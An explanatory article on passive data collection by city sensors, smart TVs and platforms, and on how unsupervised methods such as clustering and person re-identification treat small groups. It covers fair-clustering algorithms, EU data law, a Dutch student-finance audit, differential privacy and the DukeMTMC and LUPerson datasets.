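# Passive data collection by city cameras, connected devices and online platforms, and unsupervised learning from unlabelled personal data

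## Passive collection, unlabelled data and unsupervised learning

Passive data collection means recording people through sensors or services without them deliberately supplying the data. A street camera films whoever walks past, an electricity meter logs a household's use through the day, and a website records how long a visitor stays on a picture. Organisations use these records to sort people into groups, flag unusual behaviour and train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Much of the data is unlabelled, meaning that nobody has marked it with the answer a model should learn, such as a name or a category. Unsupervised learning is a family of methods for finding structure in data without those answers.

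### Data people give and data others take

The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises mostly wealthy countries on policy, distinguishes volunteered data from observed data in *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data*. People volunteer data when they explicitly share information about themselves. Data are observed when somebody else captures and records a person's activity, and the person's role is passive.

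Volunteered and observed data are often collected in the same setting. A driver volunteers a name and address when applying for a parking permit, while a camera on the same street records the driver's face. At home, a viewer volunteers a film title by typing it into a television's search box. The television may also run automatic content recognition, which takes short snapshots of the sound or picture, sends them to a company and matches them against a library of known programmes. According to *Watching the Watchers*, a technical study of the feature, 82% of US households own a television that can do this. On a social platform, a user volunteers a comment, and the platform observes how long the user paused before writing it.

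People are less aware that their data is being collected when they play a smaller part in the collection. The OECD, following a scheme that Abrams published in 2014, rates awareness as high for registrations and social network posts, medium for website cookies and loyalty cards, and low for faces on CCTV and Wi-Fi readers that locate people inside a building.

A photograph that someone posts for friends is a borderline case of passive collection. The person volunteered it, but for a different purpose, and does nothing further when the platform uses it to train a model, so the collection is passive with respect to training. An OECD summary reproduced by Price (2025) in *Policy Paper* lists this as an ordinary source of training data. According to the summary, social media companies may draw on data that people provided, or that the company observed, anywhere across their services.

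### From sensor to model

When a pedestrian crosses a junction under a roadside sensor, the sensor records measurements with a time and a place, and the operator stores them without anyone labelling them "pedestrian". *When the City Teaches the Car* (2026) describes a way to learn from such unlabelled data. Because each roadside unit stays in one spot, its background is static and traffic patterns recur, so the unit can learn to detect moving objects from its own observations. Cars driving through the city then use the units' detections as their training signal. The developers train the car's own detector offline, and it afterwards runs without the roadside units. The crossing has then contributed to a model inside vehicles the pedestrian may never encounter, and the model contains no entry that corresponds to the pedestrian.

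Labels are missing partly because they cost money. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025), a survey of models for self-driving cars, gives the expense of labelled data as a reason for methods that do without it. The expense becomes prohibitive at scale. A single camera taking ten frames a second produces 864,000 frames a day, and a worker who spent five seconds on each would need 1,200 hours to label them. For many questions a worker could not supply the label anyway, because only the person recorded knew the true answer and nobody asked them at the time.

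Passively collected data also lacks labels for sensitive attributes, the traits such as race, religion, health or age by which people may be treated unfairly. Researchers who want these labels have to ask people for them. Todt, Kablo and colleagues (2026), in *The city isn't uploading me to TikTok*, had volunteers walk past six kinds of city sensor at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). To find out which traits the recordings revealed, they asked the volunteers for details such as age and gender, and obtained explicit consent to reveal information about their ethnic background. The operator of a street camera does neither, and also has a legal reason to leave such labels out, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as the OECD notes, prohibits processing certain sensitive categories of data unless specific conditions hold.

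Leaving ethnicity unrecorded does not make the data neutral, however. Todt and colleagues point out that software can extract a walker's silhouette from thermal, depth and laser sensors, and that existing methods infer age, gender and ethnicity from silhouettes. A model may pick up a trait through its correlates, but fairness measures that compare its results between groups require the trait to have been recorded.

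### Four methods that need no labels

Clustering sorts records into groups by similarity. K-means, a common method, needs little input beyond the number of groups to look for. A utility might use it to separate households that consume most of their electricity in the evening from those that consume most of it around midday.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a record so that similar records get similar lists. Two photographs of the same red coat, taken by different cameras, should get nearly the same list, so a computer can compare the lists instead of the pictures.

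Anomaly detection flags records that differ from the usual pattern, such as a home whose consumption at three in the morning is ten times that of any other home on the street.

Self-supervised learning trains a model on a task built from the unlabelled data itself. A developer can hide a large part of an image and train the model to reconstruct it, or show it two crops of one photograph among crops of many others and train it to recognise the pair. No one has to label these images, because the developer already has the originals. *Toward Parking Spot Occupancy Recognition* (2026) applies this method to parking-lot cameras. The model trains first on generic unlabelled images, then on unlabelled images of parking lots. It needs labels only in the last step, when it learns to tell occupied spaces from empty ones, and none of those labels have to come from the car park where the system will operate.

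People still choose how many groups to look for and how unusual a record must be before it triggers an alert. They also name the groups. An analyst might call a cluster of homes "retired couples" when the homes were grouped only by their steady daytime use, and colleagues may then treat the name as a fact about everyone in the cluster.

### Too few records, too many records

A group is under-represented when its share of the records is smaller than its share of the population concerned, and over-represented when its share is larger, often because the group is watched more. Detecting either requires a coverage audit, which compares the people who appear in a dataset with an independent count of those who should.

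In a hypothetical city of 100,000 residents, 20,000 live in one district, and cameras record a million passers-by a week, half of them in that district. The district has a fifth of the population but half of the records, which is 25 records per resident per week, compared with about six elsewhere. This simple audit assumes that the people recorded in each area live there, but commuters and shoppers also pass the cameras, and a census counts only residents.

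Sensor placement causes some of these gaps, because a street without sensors produces no data. It also causes duplicates, because a street with ten sensors can record the same person ten times. Device ownership causes gaps too. If 82% of US households have a television that can report what is on, the other 18% leave no viewing record of this kind, and the data don't identify them.

Refusal also changes who appears in the data, and the chance to refuse depends on where a person lives. In February 2026, Zuberi's *Texas AG, Samsung Reach Agreement on Smart TV Data Collection* reported that Samsung would stop collecting content recognition data from Texans who had not expressly consented. If many of them decline, Texans will make up a smaller share of Samsung's viewing data for reasons unrelated to what they watch. A refusal may also fail to take effect. *Watching the Watchers* tested this with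 5,943 automated experiments on 12 televisions, with content recognition switched on and again after opting out. Opting out does not always stop the traffic, according to TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work*.

A developer may also leave out a whole country, for instance where the law requires consent that the developer does not have. The gap matters most where conditions vary by place, as they do in traffic. *When the City Teaches the Car* stresses that road layout, infrastructure and driving patterns differ considerably between cities and regions, so a model trained without data from a country's streets starts at a disadvantage there.

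Asking everyone for permission can also produce an unrepresentative sample, because only some people agree. The KIT team invited 1,574 people from a student panel and ended up with 172. Their average age was 23, about 60% were men, and 78% had a background in computing or engineering. The team also required participants to be able to walk without assistance, so a gait model built from those recordings would be based on no examples of people with walking frames.

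Under-representation usually harms a group because the model fits it badly. The model misses members of the group, confuses them with one another or forces them into a category made for other people. Over-representation more often leads to closer watching, which persists even when the model works equally well for everybody. If the system in the imaginary city wrongly flags one passer-by in every 10,000, it produces 100 false alerts a week. Fifty of these occur in the district with a fifth of the residents, so each resident there faces four times the risk of a false alert that other residents face. This can happen even if nobody designed the system with that district in mind.

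The remedies conflict, because recording more of a poorly covered group may improve the model's accuracy for its members but also puts them under more surveillance. The same people can suffer both harms, since an anomaly detector trained on few records of a group may flag its ordinary behaviour as suspicious.

### What people believe city sensors can tell

People's objections to being recorded depend on whether they know what a recording reveals. To test this in the KIT study, Todt and colleagues built a mock train-station turnstile in November 2024 and mounted six sensors on it: a video camera, a thermal camera, a depth camera (which measures distances to points in the scene), a LiDAR unit (which does so with laser light), a radar and a Wi-Fi device. Before walking through, participants stated which of six attributes each sensor could reveal (identity, gender, age, origin, hair colour and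 skin colour) and how concerned they would be to encounter it in public. The researchers then split them at random into two groups of 86. One group walked through while the researchers pointed out the sensors by name. The other also saw live pictures of what the sensors recorded, except for Wi-Fi, whose raw signal yields no readable image. Afterwards both groups answered the questions again.

All six sensors can identify people, according to the research the team reviewed, though the radar evidence comes from datasets of at most 95 people. Most participants thought only video and Wi-Fi could. Their concern depended on what they could imagine seeing. The results below give average concern on a scale from 1 ("not at all concerned") to 5 ("extremely concerned").

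| Sensor | At least slightly concerned at the start (all 172) | Average concern before and after seeing the data (second group) |
|---|---|---|
| Video camera | 78.5% | 2.54 → 2.86 |
| Thermal camera | 60.5% | 2.11 → 2.50 |
| Wi-Fi | 57% | no picture available |
| Depth camera | 54.7% | 1.97 → 2.21 |
| LiDAR | 42.5% | 1.95 → 1.92 |
| Radar | 37.8% | 1.65 → 1.33 |

Only the changes for video, thermal and radar were statistically significant. Many people had wrongly assumed that a thermal image was too vague to identify anyone, and after seeing one, more of them believed that it could reveal identity, age and origin.

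The radar pictures misled participants, who became less likely to believe that radar could reveal gender and age, which it can. Participants also became more certain, and the share who did not know whether to be concerned fell from about 12% to 2%. Radar output looks like a scatter of coloured points, and people who could make little sense of the picture assumed that the data contained little information. The display also left out velocity, one of the four dimensions the radar measures, which may well be informative for a method that recognises people by how they move.

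Respondents made a different kind of mistake about Wi-Fi. About 71% correctly believed that it could reveal identity, but they were thinking of logging on to a public network. Many of those who felt no concern said that using such networks is voluntary. Wi-Fi sensing works even on people who carry no device, because a body disturbs the signals passing between nearby devices in a way distinctive enough to tell people apart. Some of the misunderstanding may come from the questionnaire, which did not explain that the study meant this technique.

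The averages come from a sample of young Germans with technical training, which limits how well they generalise. The wider public probably misjudges radar at least as much, and Todt and colleagues suspect that their figures understate the misconceptions.

### Consent to a sensor

To consent to a sensor, a person needs some way to refuse it and needs to know that it is there and roughly what it reveals. People often lack this knowledge about city sensors. According to openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen communication and participation regarding sensors*, citizens are hardly aware of these systems, and cities have no standard way of informing them.

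Better signs would tell people that a sensor is present but would not help them understand what it does. In Amsterdam, residents' distrust of cameras has become an argument for other sensors. *Requirement for crowd sensing systems*, from the AMS Institute, a research body in the city, reports strong reservations even about privacy-friendly cameras and concludes that the city must consider alternatives such as radar. The institute has also presented a radar crowd sensor as a privacy-friendly alternative to CCTV. A device that transmits only a head count may well be privacy-friendly, but radar is not inherently so, and passers-by cannot tell which processing the operator has chosen. People who agree to radar because they believe it cannot identify anyone have not agreed to being identified by it.

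Explaining a sensor seems to work better than showing people its raw output. Todt and colleagues cite earlier interviews by Sahoo and colleagues with 70 people about thermal imaging. Those who had watched an explanatory video were more cautious than the rest. Todt and colleagues recommend that public information describe what a sensor allows others to infer, that regulators check claims of privacy-friendliness, and that cities choose the sensor that collects the least data when several would do.

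A way to refuse is harder to provide. A television has a settings menu, but a commuter who objects to data collection at the turnstile can avoid it only by not taking the train, and staying off the station's Wi-Fi does not prevent Wi-Fi sensing. With unsupervised learning, an operator may cluster stored records years later and find groups that nobody had in mind at the time of recording, so no notice at the turnstile could have described them. One person's refusal also does not remove the pattern that similar people leave in the data, which raises questions of group privacy.

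## How clustering treats small and large groups

K-means represents each cluster by a single point, its centre. It searches for the grouping that minimises the sum of squared distances between the records and their centres:

cost = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is record i, m(i) is the centre of its cluster, and the double bars denote straight-line distance. Squaring makes one distant record count for more than several near ones. Each record adds a term to the sum, so a group's influence on the result also grows with its number of records.

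The analyst sets the number of clusters, k, and chooses k starting centres, often by picking records at random. The algorithm then assigns each record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the records assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments no longer change. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between records and their assigned centres.

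### How a minority loses its cluster

Suppose a transport planner has phone records showing the hour at which each of 1,000 residents is most active, and can pay for extra buses at two times of day. Activity peaks at hour 8 for 450 residents, at hour 11 for another 450, and at hour 15 for a minority of 100. The planner runs k-means with k = 2, so two of the three groups must share a cluster.

Because everyone in a group peaks at the same hour, merging two groups adds n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × d² to the total squared error, where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes and d is the number of hours between their peaks.

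| Groups sharing a cluster | Size factor n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) | Squared distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 11 and hour 15 | 82 | 16 | 1,309 |
| Hour 8 and hour 11 | 225 | 9 | 2,025 |
| Hour 8 and hour 15 | 82 | 49 | 4,009 |

The solution with the lowest total squared error merges the minority with the hour-11 group, although these are four hours apart and the two large groups are only three hours apart. The shared centre falls at about 11:44, so the second bus runs 44 minutes late for 450 people and more than three hours early for the minority. The minority's average squared error is 10.7, compared with 0.26 for everyone else.

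If the other groups stay the same, the minority gets its own cluster once it has more than about 176 records. Passive collection can easily produce a number of records that doesn't match the number of people. A minority of 200 people would get its own cluster if all of them were recorded, but if half carried phones that supplied no data, the dataset would include only 100 of them and k-means would merge them with their neighbours. Group size matters in the same way when a developer clusters photographs to choose training images, as Meta did with pictures from Instagram.

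The planner might still find the other grouping. If the starting centres are at hours 8 and 15, the residents who peak at 11 join the hour-8 cluster, its centre moves to 9.5, and the algorithm stops with the minority in its own cluster. If the starting centres are two residents drawn at random with different peak hours, they include a member of the minority about 31% of the time, and every such start ends this way. But analysts usually run k-means from many starts and keep the result with the lowest total squared distance between residents and their cluster centres, so here they would discard every run that gave the minority its own cluster.

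Adding a third cluster would solve the problem in this example. With real data the benefit is less certain, because people within a large group also differ from one another, and k-means may use the extra cluster to split that group in two.

### Two definitions of a fair clustering

Chierichetti and others introduced fair clustering in 2017. Their definition requires each protected group to make up roughly the same share of every cluster as it does of the whole dataset. The idea follows the legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a decision procedure should not burden some groups more than others, even if it does not explicitly refer to them.

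The usual measure is balance. For each cluster, the analyst divides the number of people from the smaller group by the number from the larger group, and the lowest ratio is the balance of the whole clustering. The planner's data have a balance of 100/900, or 0.11. Ordinary k-means produces a balance of 0 because the hour-8 cluster contains nobody from the minority.

To restore the balance to 0.11, the planner can put 50 members of the minority in each cluster. The centres move to 8.7 and 11.4, and the minority's average squared error rises from 10.7 to about 26. This satisfies the definition, but the buses now suit the minority much less well. The choice of which 50 people go into each cluster is also arbitrary, since all 100 have the same peak hour.

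A rival definition requires the average error to be about the same for each group. Taken literally, it would allow the planner to give the minority its own cluster but schedule its bus at 13:30 instead of 15:00, which would make both groups' average squared error 2.25 while helping nobody. A more sensible version minimises the error of the group with the highest average error. In this example, it gives the minority its own cluster and a bus at 15:00.

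| Rule | Total cost | Minority's average squared error | Everyone else's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary k-means | 1,309 | 10.7 | 0.26 |
| Equal shares in each cluster | 2,925 | 26.3 | 0.33 |
| Lowest error for the worst-served group | 2,025 | 0 | 2.25 |

Which definition to use depends on what the clusters are for. Error matters most when a centre stands in for a person, as it does in a bus timetable. Shares matter more when an organisation treats one cluster differently from the rest. If the transport company sent its ticket inspectors to check only one cluster, and that cluster contained only the minority, the policy would expose all the minority members in it to inspection. Equal shares would spread the inspections across the groups in proportion to their size. An organisation that uses the same clusters for both purposes cannot satisfy both definitions in this example.

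### Enforcing equal shares

Ordinary k-means assigns each record to its nearest centre, regardless of where the others go. If a rule sets each group's share of a cluster, however, whether one person may join depends on who else is in it. To handle this, Chierichetti and others first built small sets of records, called fairlets, each with the required mix of groups, and then clustered the fairlets as if each were a single record.

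Fixing the sets in advance can bring together people who fit badly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Clustering via Alignment*, instead choose the sets and the centres together. When the two groups are equally large, their algorithm matches every member of one group with a member of the other and keeps each pair in the same cluster, which guarantees equal shares. The average cost for a pair with values x and y and centre m then splits into two parts:

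cost per person = ‖x − y‖² / 4 + ‖(x + y)/2 − m‖²

When records are paired across the two groups, the squared error has two parts. The first depends only on how different the partners are, and no choice of centre can reduce it. For a resident who peaks at hour 8 and a partner who peaks at hour 15, it is 12.25 each. The second is ordinary k-means applied to the midpoints of the pairs. Requiring equal shares therefore adds more error the more the two groups differ in behaviour. The algorithm alternates between improving the matches and moving the centres. In a small illustration with four records from each group and two clusters, it reached perfect balance with an error of 9.82, against 10.22 for fairlets.

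*Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann, 2026) keeps the two steps of k-means but adds the required shares as constraints on the assignment step. A tolerance between 0 and 1 sets how strict the constraints are. At 0 every cluster must match the balance of the whole dataset, and at 1 the requirement disappears. With a tolerance of 0.5, the planner would need a balance of only 0.056, which takes 25 members of the minority in the hour-8 cluster. The total squared error would be 2,189 and the minority's average squared error about 20, so even half the requirement nearly doubles the minority's error.

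Computing time also used to be an obstacle. The most precise version of Mantuano and colleagues' method handles up to 100,000 records. For larger datasets, they first combine neighbouring records into representatives and cluster those. On a dataset of nearly 2.5 million records, this found better solutions than a 2019 algorithm by Backurs and others and took 99.7% less time. But faster computers and algorithms cannot remove the loss of fit, because the constraint itself causes it.

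Continuous collection is also a problem for most fair clustering algorithms, because they learn assignments only for the records they were given. They have no rule for fairly placing a new person's record when it arrives from a camera or meter. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) address this in *Fair Model-Based Clustering* by describing each cluster as a probability distribution, so the model can give any new record a probability of belonging to each cluster. The model's size does not grow with the number of people, and it can learn from small batches, with fairness checked on a random sample of the data. However, a model that is fair on the sample is only approximately fair on the whole dataset.

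People also belong to several groups at once. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 possible subgroups, many with only a handful of members. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*, measure unfairness for each subgroup by comparing how its members and the whole population are distributed over the clusters. They multiply the difference by the subgroup's share of the population so that tiny subgroups do not dominate the result.

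That weighting makes the problem solvable but gives small subgroups little protection. The difference before weighting can never exceed 2, so a subgroup with 1% of the population can contribute at most 0.02, even if the algorithm puts all its members in a cluster of their own. An organisation that accepted a gap of 0.02 would place no limit on how it treated such a subgroup. Small deviations can also add up across subgroups. Lee and colleagues show that a clustering can pass the test for every combination of attributes and still be unbalanced on a single attribute such as gender, and they add a separate check for this.

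### Auditing and data minimisation

All these algorithms, like most methods for detecting bias, need to know which group each person belongs to. Deleting that information can backfire. Mantuano and colleagues cite research on a college admissions tool in which removing data on race made the top-ranked pool less diverse without making it academically stronger.

Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, organisations may collect no more personal data than their purpose requires. Article 9 restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other special categories, but not age or gender. An auditor can therefore usually check more easily how clustering treats groups defined by age or gender.

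Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally contained a narrow exception that allowed providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them, to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

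Article 4a keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems and extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The newly added organisations may rely on it only for bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. All of them must show that the processing is strictly necessary and that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also limit reuse, pseudonymise and secure the data, control and document access, and prevent other parties from accessing the data. They must delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, and record why they needed the data.

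The article does not require the newly added organisations to look for bias. For high-risk systems, the duty to do so takes effect after the permission. The main requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk as part of regulated products.

In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked for the wider permission to have a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, but did not reject it, the National Law Review reported. The European Disability Forum, which represents disabled people's organisations, objected more fundamentally. EDF (2026) argued that lawmakers should have placed stronger duties on developers and users of AI, and that easier processing of sensitive data is especially dangerous for groups who already face discrimination. The final text partly meets the authorities' request,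 since the old safeguards now apply to everyone who uses the permission. It does little to address the Forum's complaint, because an organisation may collect a disabled customer's sensitive data but has no new duty to correct any problems it finds.

The permission also does not provide labels that passive collection never recorded. A camera operator who inferred them from people's appearance would create sensitive data, some of it wrong, about passers-by who never agreed to it. The ban on access by other parties may make it hard to bring in an independent auditor.

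### The Dutch student-finance audit

Auditors who lack data on sensitive attributes can look for unequally treated groups without naming any group beforehand. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on data from the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*. The data came from administrative records rather than sensors, but it also lacked sensitive attributes.

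DUO pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents. Between 2012 and 2023 it used a points system to select students for checks on where they really lived. The system multiplied a factor for the type of education by points for age and for distance from the parents' address, with a small adjustment for some registration histories. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. A 21-year-old living three kilometres from home would normally score 78 in the lowest level of vocational education but 52 at university.

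The system scored more than 350,000 students without referring to ethnicity, but it contributed to indirect discrimination against students who were born outside Europe or had a parent who was. In 2024 the education minister apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

The auditors gave their clustering tool only the three characteristics that DUO had scored and the resulting label, high risk or not. The tool starts with all students in one cluster, then repeatedly splits in two the cluster where the label varies most. It does this with k-modes, a version of k-means for categorical data that uses the most common value instead of the average. It keeps a split only if both parts are large enough and at least one has a share of high-risk students no lower than before the split. The auditors built the clusters on 80% of the data and tested the differences on the remaining 20%.

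The data for 2014, the last year in which all types of student could receive the grant, covered 248,649 students. The auditors left out 34,050 students whom the system had not assigned a risk category, for example because the distance to their parents was unknown. The tool divided the other 214,599 into three clusters.

| Cluster | Students | High risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
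|---|---|---|---|
| University students, typically living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The differences in high-risk labels were statistically significant. Clustering the data for 2019, when the grant was mostly limited to vocational students, gave two clusters with a similar pattern. In one cluster, 46% of students had a high-risk label and an estimated 36% had a non-European migration background, compared with 17% and 14% in the other.

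Holstege and colleagues estimated the migration figures afterwards, without the tool, from totals that the national statistics office had compiled for each combination of education, age and distance. Without those totals, an auditor would have learned that DUO flagged vocational students who lived near their parents, which follows from the points system, but would have had to guess that this burden fell on an ethnic minority. Investigators can use the method to decide where to look, but Holstege and colleagues say that it cannot establish unlawful discrimination without human judgement.

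The clusters also match the minority only loosely. According to the table, only about a third of the students with a non-European migration background were in the high-risk cluster, and most students in that cluster did not have such a background. An organisation that compensated everyone in the cluster would miss most of the minority and compensate many people outside it.

The audit was also limited because DUO had checked only 3,179 students by hand. It compared how often the system flagged each cluster but could not measure how often the system was wrong.

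Small groups pose the hardest problem for this kind of audit. The auditors considered minimum cluster sizes from 5,000 to 30,000 students for 2014, and from 1,000 to 5,000 for 2019. In either year, a few hundred students whom the system treated badly could not have formed their own cluster and would have been hidden in a larger one, as the planner's minority was.

Smaller clusters would produce false alarms. Holstege and colleagues ran simulations on artificial data with no bias against any group, and the tool still found apparent differences when they tested it on the same records used to form the clusters. Testing on new records removed this effect. A stricter threshold, which accounts for testing several clusters at once, kept false alarms at the expected 5% but made real differences harder to detect, especially for small groups, which have fewer records in the test set.

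### Privacy noise and small groups

Privacy protections can also hide small groups. The Dutch statistics office rounded its totals to the nearest ten and withheld totals for groups of fewer than ten people. Other systems set a minimum group size, as Google did when it grouped browser users by interest.

Differential privacy, a more formal protection, guarantees that a published result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. A number called epsilon sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values are stricter. At epsilon 0.1, one person's presence can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. To achieve this for a count, the publisher can add random noise with a standard deviation of √2/epsilon, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak.

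At epsilon 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, whatever the size of the count. That is only 0.7% of a count of 2,000, which stays usable, but 71% of a count of 20, which may then mean very little.

The noise can make a coverage audit inaccurate for small groups. Suppose a census leads an auditor to expect 40 members of a group in a dataset that contains only 20. The noise has about a 1 in 15 chance of raising the published count to 40 or more, which hides the shortfall, and about the same chance of lowering it to zero or below, which makes the group appear to be missing altogether. For a group with 2,000 records where the auditor expected 4,000, the chance of either error is negligible.

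Such protection also makes clustering less accurate. A cluster's centre is the sum of its residents' peak hours divided by the number of residents, and in the simplest version the planner adds noise to the sum. One resident can change that sum by up to 24, so the noise must be 24 times as large as for a count, with a standard deviation of about 339. Dividing by the number of residents gives a typical error of 45 minutes for a cluster of 450 people and 3.4 hours for a cluster of 100. Even if the planner gave the minority its own cluster, its bus might be scheduled hours away from its actual peak.

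A larger epsilon would make the counts more accurate. At epsilon 1 the standard deviation of a count falls to 1.4, or 7% of a count of 20, but one person's record can then change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 2.7. Small groups therefore give an auditor the strongest argument under Article 4a that the audit needs the original records because anonymised data is not enough. Their members are also the easiest to re-identify if those records leak.

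## Pedestrians matched across street cameras without labels

Person re-identification means recognising the same pedestrian in footage from different cameras without knowing the person's name. An operator supplies one picture (the query), and software ranks a large collection of others (the gallery) by how closely they resemble it. Street cameras often fail to capture a usable face, so the software relies mainly on the whole body and the colour of clothes and bags. *A Review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (Asperti, Fiorilla and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty of the task to changes in viewpoint, pose, lighting and image quality between cameras.

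Supervised methods learn from pictures that people have sorted by identity, which is slow work. For *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024), Sedighi Moghaddam, Anvari and colleagues recruited more than 20 annotators to outline and follow pedestrians in footage from Iran and Iraq. The three most experienced members of their lab then matched each person across cameras. Unsupervised methods replace sorting by hand with clustering.

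### From footage to provisional identities

Iqbal, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Pseudo-Label Refinement for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Person Re-Identification*, use a recent version of the standard method, which runs in a loop:

1. A detector finds each person in the footage and cuts out a rectangular picture.
2. A neural network turns each picture into an embedding.
3. A clustering algorithm groups pictures whose embeddings lie close together.
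4. Each cluster becomes a provisional identity, or pseudo-label. Every picture in cluster 212 now counts as a picture of "person 212".
5. The network trains on the pseudo-labels as if they were true.
6. The improved network computes new embeddings, and the process returns to step 3. Iqbal and colleagues repeat it 50 times.

They first train their network on labelled pictures from a different set of cameras, so the method needs no labels from the cameras where it will operate. Fully unsupervised methods skip this stage and usually start from a network trained on general images.

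The developer sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours for DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm, but doesn't have to specify how many people the footage contains. A picture with enough neighbours inside the radius starts a cluster, which grows for as long as it reaches more pictures that also have enough neighbours. DBSCAN treats pictures outside every cluster as noise, and Iqbal and colleagues leave these out of that round of training.

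In step 5, part of the training compares three pictures at a time: a starting picture, another with the same pseudo-label and a third with a different one. The network tries to reduce this penalty:

penalty = max(0, d(same) − d(different) + 0.3)

Here d is the squared distance from the starting picture's embedding. The penalty is zero only when d is at least 0.3 larger for the picture with a different label than for the one with the same label. The algorithm picks the hardest examples in each batch, which are the most distant picture with the same label and the closest one with a different label.

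### Merged and divided people

Choosing the hardest examples also makes the method sensitive to wrong clusters. If two similar people share a cluster, the most distant picture in that cluster probably shows the other person, and training pulls the two people's embeddings closer together. If one person's pictures are split between two clusters, the closest picture from a different cluster may well show that same person, and training pushes that person's embeddings apart. The next round of clustering then starts from embeddings that contain the mistake.

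A single radius cannot suit everyone. Suppose pictures of the same person usually lie 0.3 apart and pictures of different people 0.8 apart, so a radius of 0.5 separates people well. At a funeral where everyone wears black, pictures of different people might lie only 0.45 apart, and the algorithm would merge the mourners into one identity. A radius of 0.4 would separate them, but it would also split the pictures of a passer-by whose front and back views lie 0.45 apart. K-means merged the transport planner's minority because the group was small, whereas DBSCAN can merge people in any group if the network places their pictures close together.

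Skewed images make it more likely that different people will be merged. A network trained on few images of women in headscarves is unlikely to learn the details that distinguish one from another, so it tends to place them close together. People recorded only once or twice may have too few images to form a cluster and be dropped as noise. Someone who passes the same cameras every day appears in many images and is probably easier to follow.

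Iqbal and colleagues try to limit the damage by scoring how far each pseudo-label can be trusted. The score reflects how well a picture fits its cluster, whether neighbouring pictures share its label, how close the nearest other cluster is and whether the assignment has stayed stable between rounds. The algorithm keeps reliable labels, changes a doubtful one only if another cluster has strong support, and gives the most ambiguous pictures no identity in that round. Forcing a new identity on uncertain pictures instead lowered the method's overall score on a difficult test by 3.5 percentage points. Using the same thresholds for all clusters lowered it by 2.4 points, which suggests that a uniform standard works badly for some clusters.

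### DukeMTMC

Researchers often test unsupervised methods on labelled collections, hiding the labels during training and using them afterwards to score the results. One such collection was drawn from DukeMTMC (Duke Multi-Target, Multi-Camera). In 2014 a research team set up eight cameras near the chapel of Duke University in North Carolina and filmed people walking between lectures. According to Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset*, the team recorded more than 14 hours of video showing about 2,000 people.

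Carlo Tomasi, the computer scientist behind the study, explained how the team handled consent in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the student newspaper, The Chronicle. The team put up posters at every entrance to the area with contact details for anyone who wanted their data erased, and nobody asked for this. Tomasi apologised for departing from the ethics board's guidance by recording outdoors instead of indoors and by releasing the data without protections.

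The posters relied on passers-by noticing them, understanding the project and writing in. People who learned of the project later had no obvious remedy. The Chronicle's *You asked about the Duke data set study* (2019) reported finding no list of the people recorded and noted that none might exist, because the research did not require names. The lack of names gave people some privacy but made it hard for them to find and delete their own pictures.

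Tomasi wrote that he had never worked on facial recognition and had no interest in identifying people. Other researchers turned the footage into collections for person re-identification, and some of the pictures ended up in a face recognition dataset. Harvey examined more than 100 papers that used the data and found users at the Chinese surveillance technology companies Hikvision and SenseTime, and at IBM and the US Department of Homeland Security. The Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) reported that two Chinese military academies also tested software on the data.

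Duke withdrew the dataset after Harvey's research and an investigation by the Financial Times. Harvey dates the withdrawal to May 2019, while *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) dates it to 2 June. By October 2020, at least 135 more papers had used the dataset, according to Biometric Update's *research ethics in machine vision need some attention*. Researchers at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, explained that withdrawn datasets survive through collections derived from them, and found that this had also happened with a set of celebrity faces that Microsoft had removed.

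Researchers still use the Duke images. *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2025) notes that the creators of the Duke datasets abandoned them over privacy concerns, yet it reports tests on three of the datasets. *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (2026) used 36,411 Duke images of 1,404 people in November 2026, more than seven years after the withdrawal.

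### LUPerson

In *Unsupervised Pre-training for Person Re-identification*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) built the LUPerson dataset from YouTube videos instead of installing cameras. They downloaded more than 70,000 videos by searching for the names of 100 cities together with phrases such as "street view". After discarding duplicates, still images and very short clips, they ran a person detector on every hundredth frame and kept 4,180,243 pictures of pedestrians. To estimate the number of people, they took the largest number visible in any one frame of each video and added these up, which gave 219,848. This method misses people who appear only in other frames and can count someone twice if they appear in two videos.

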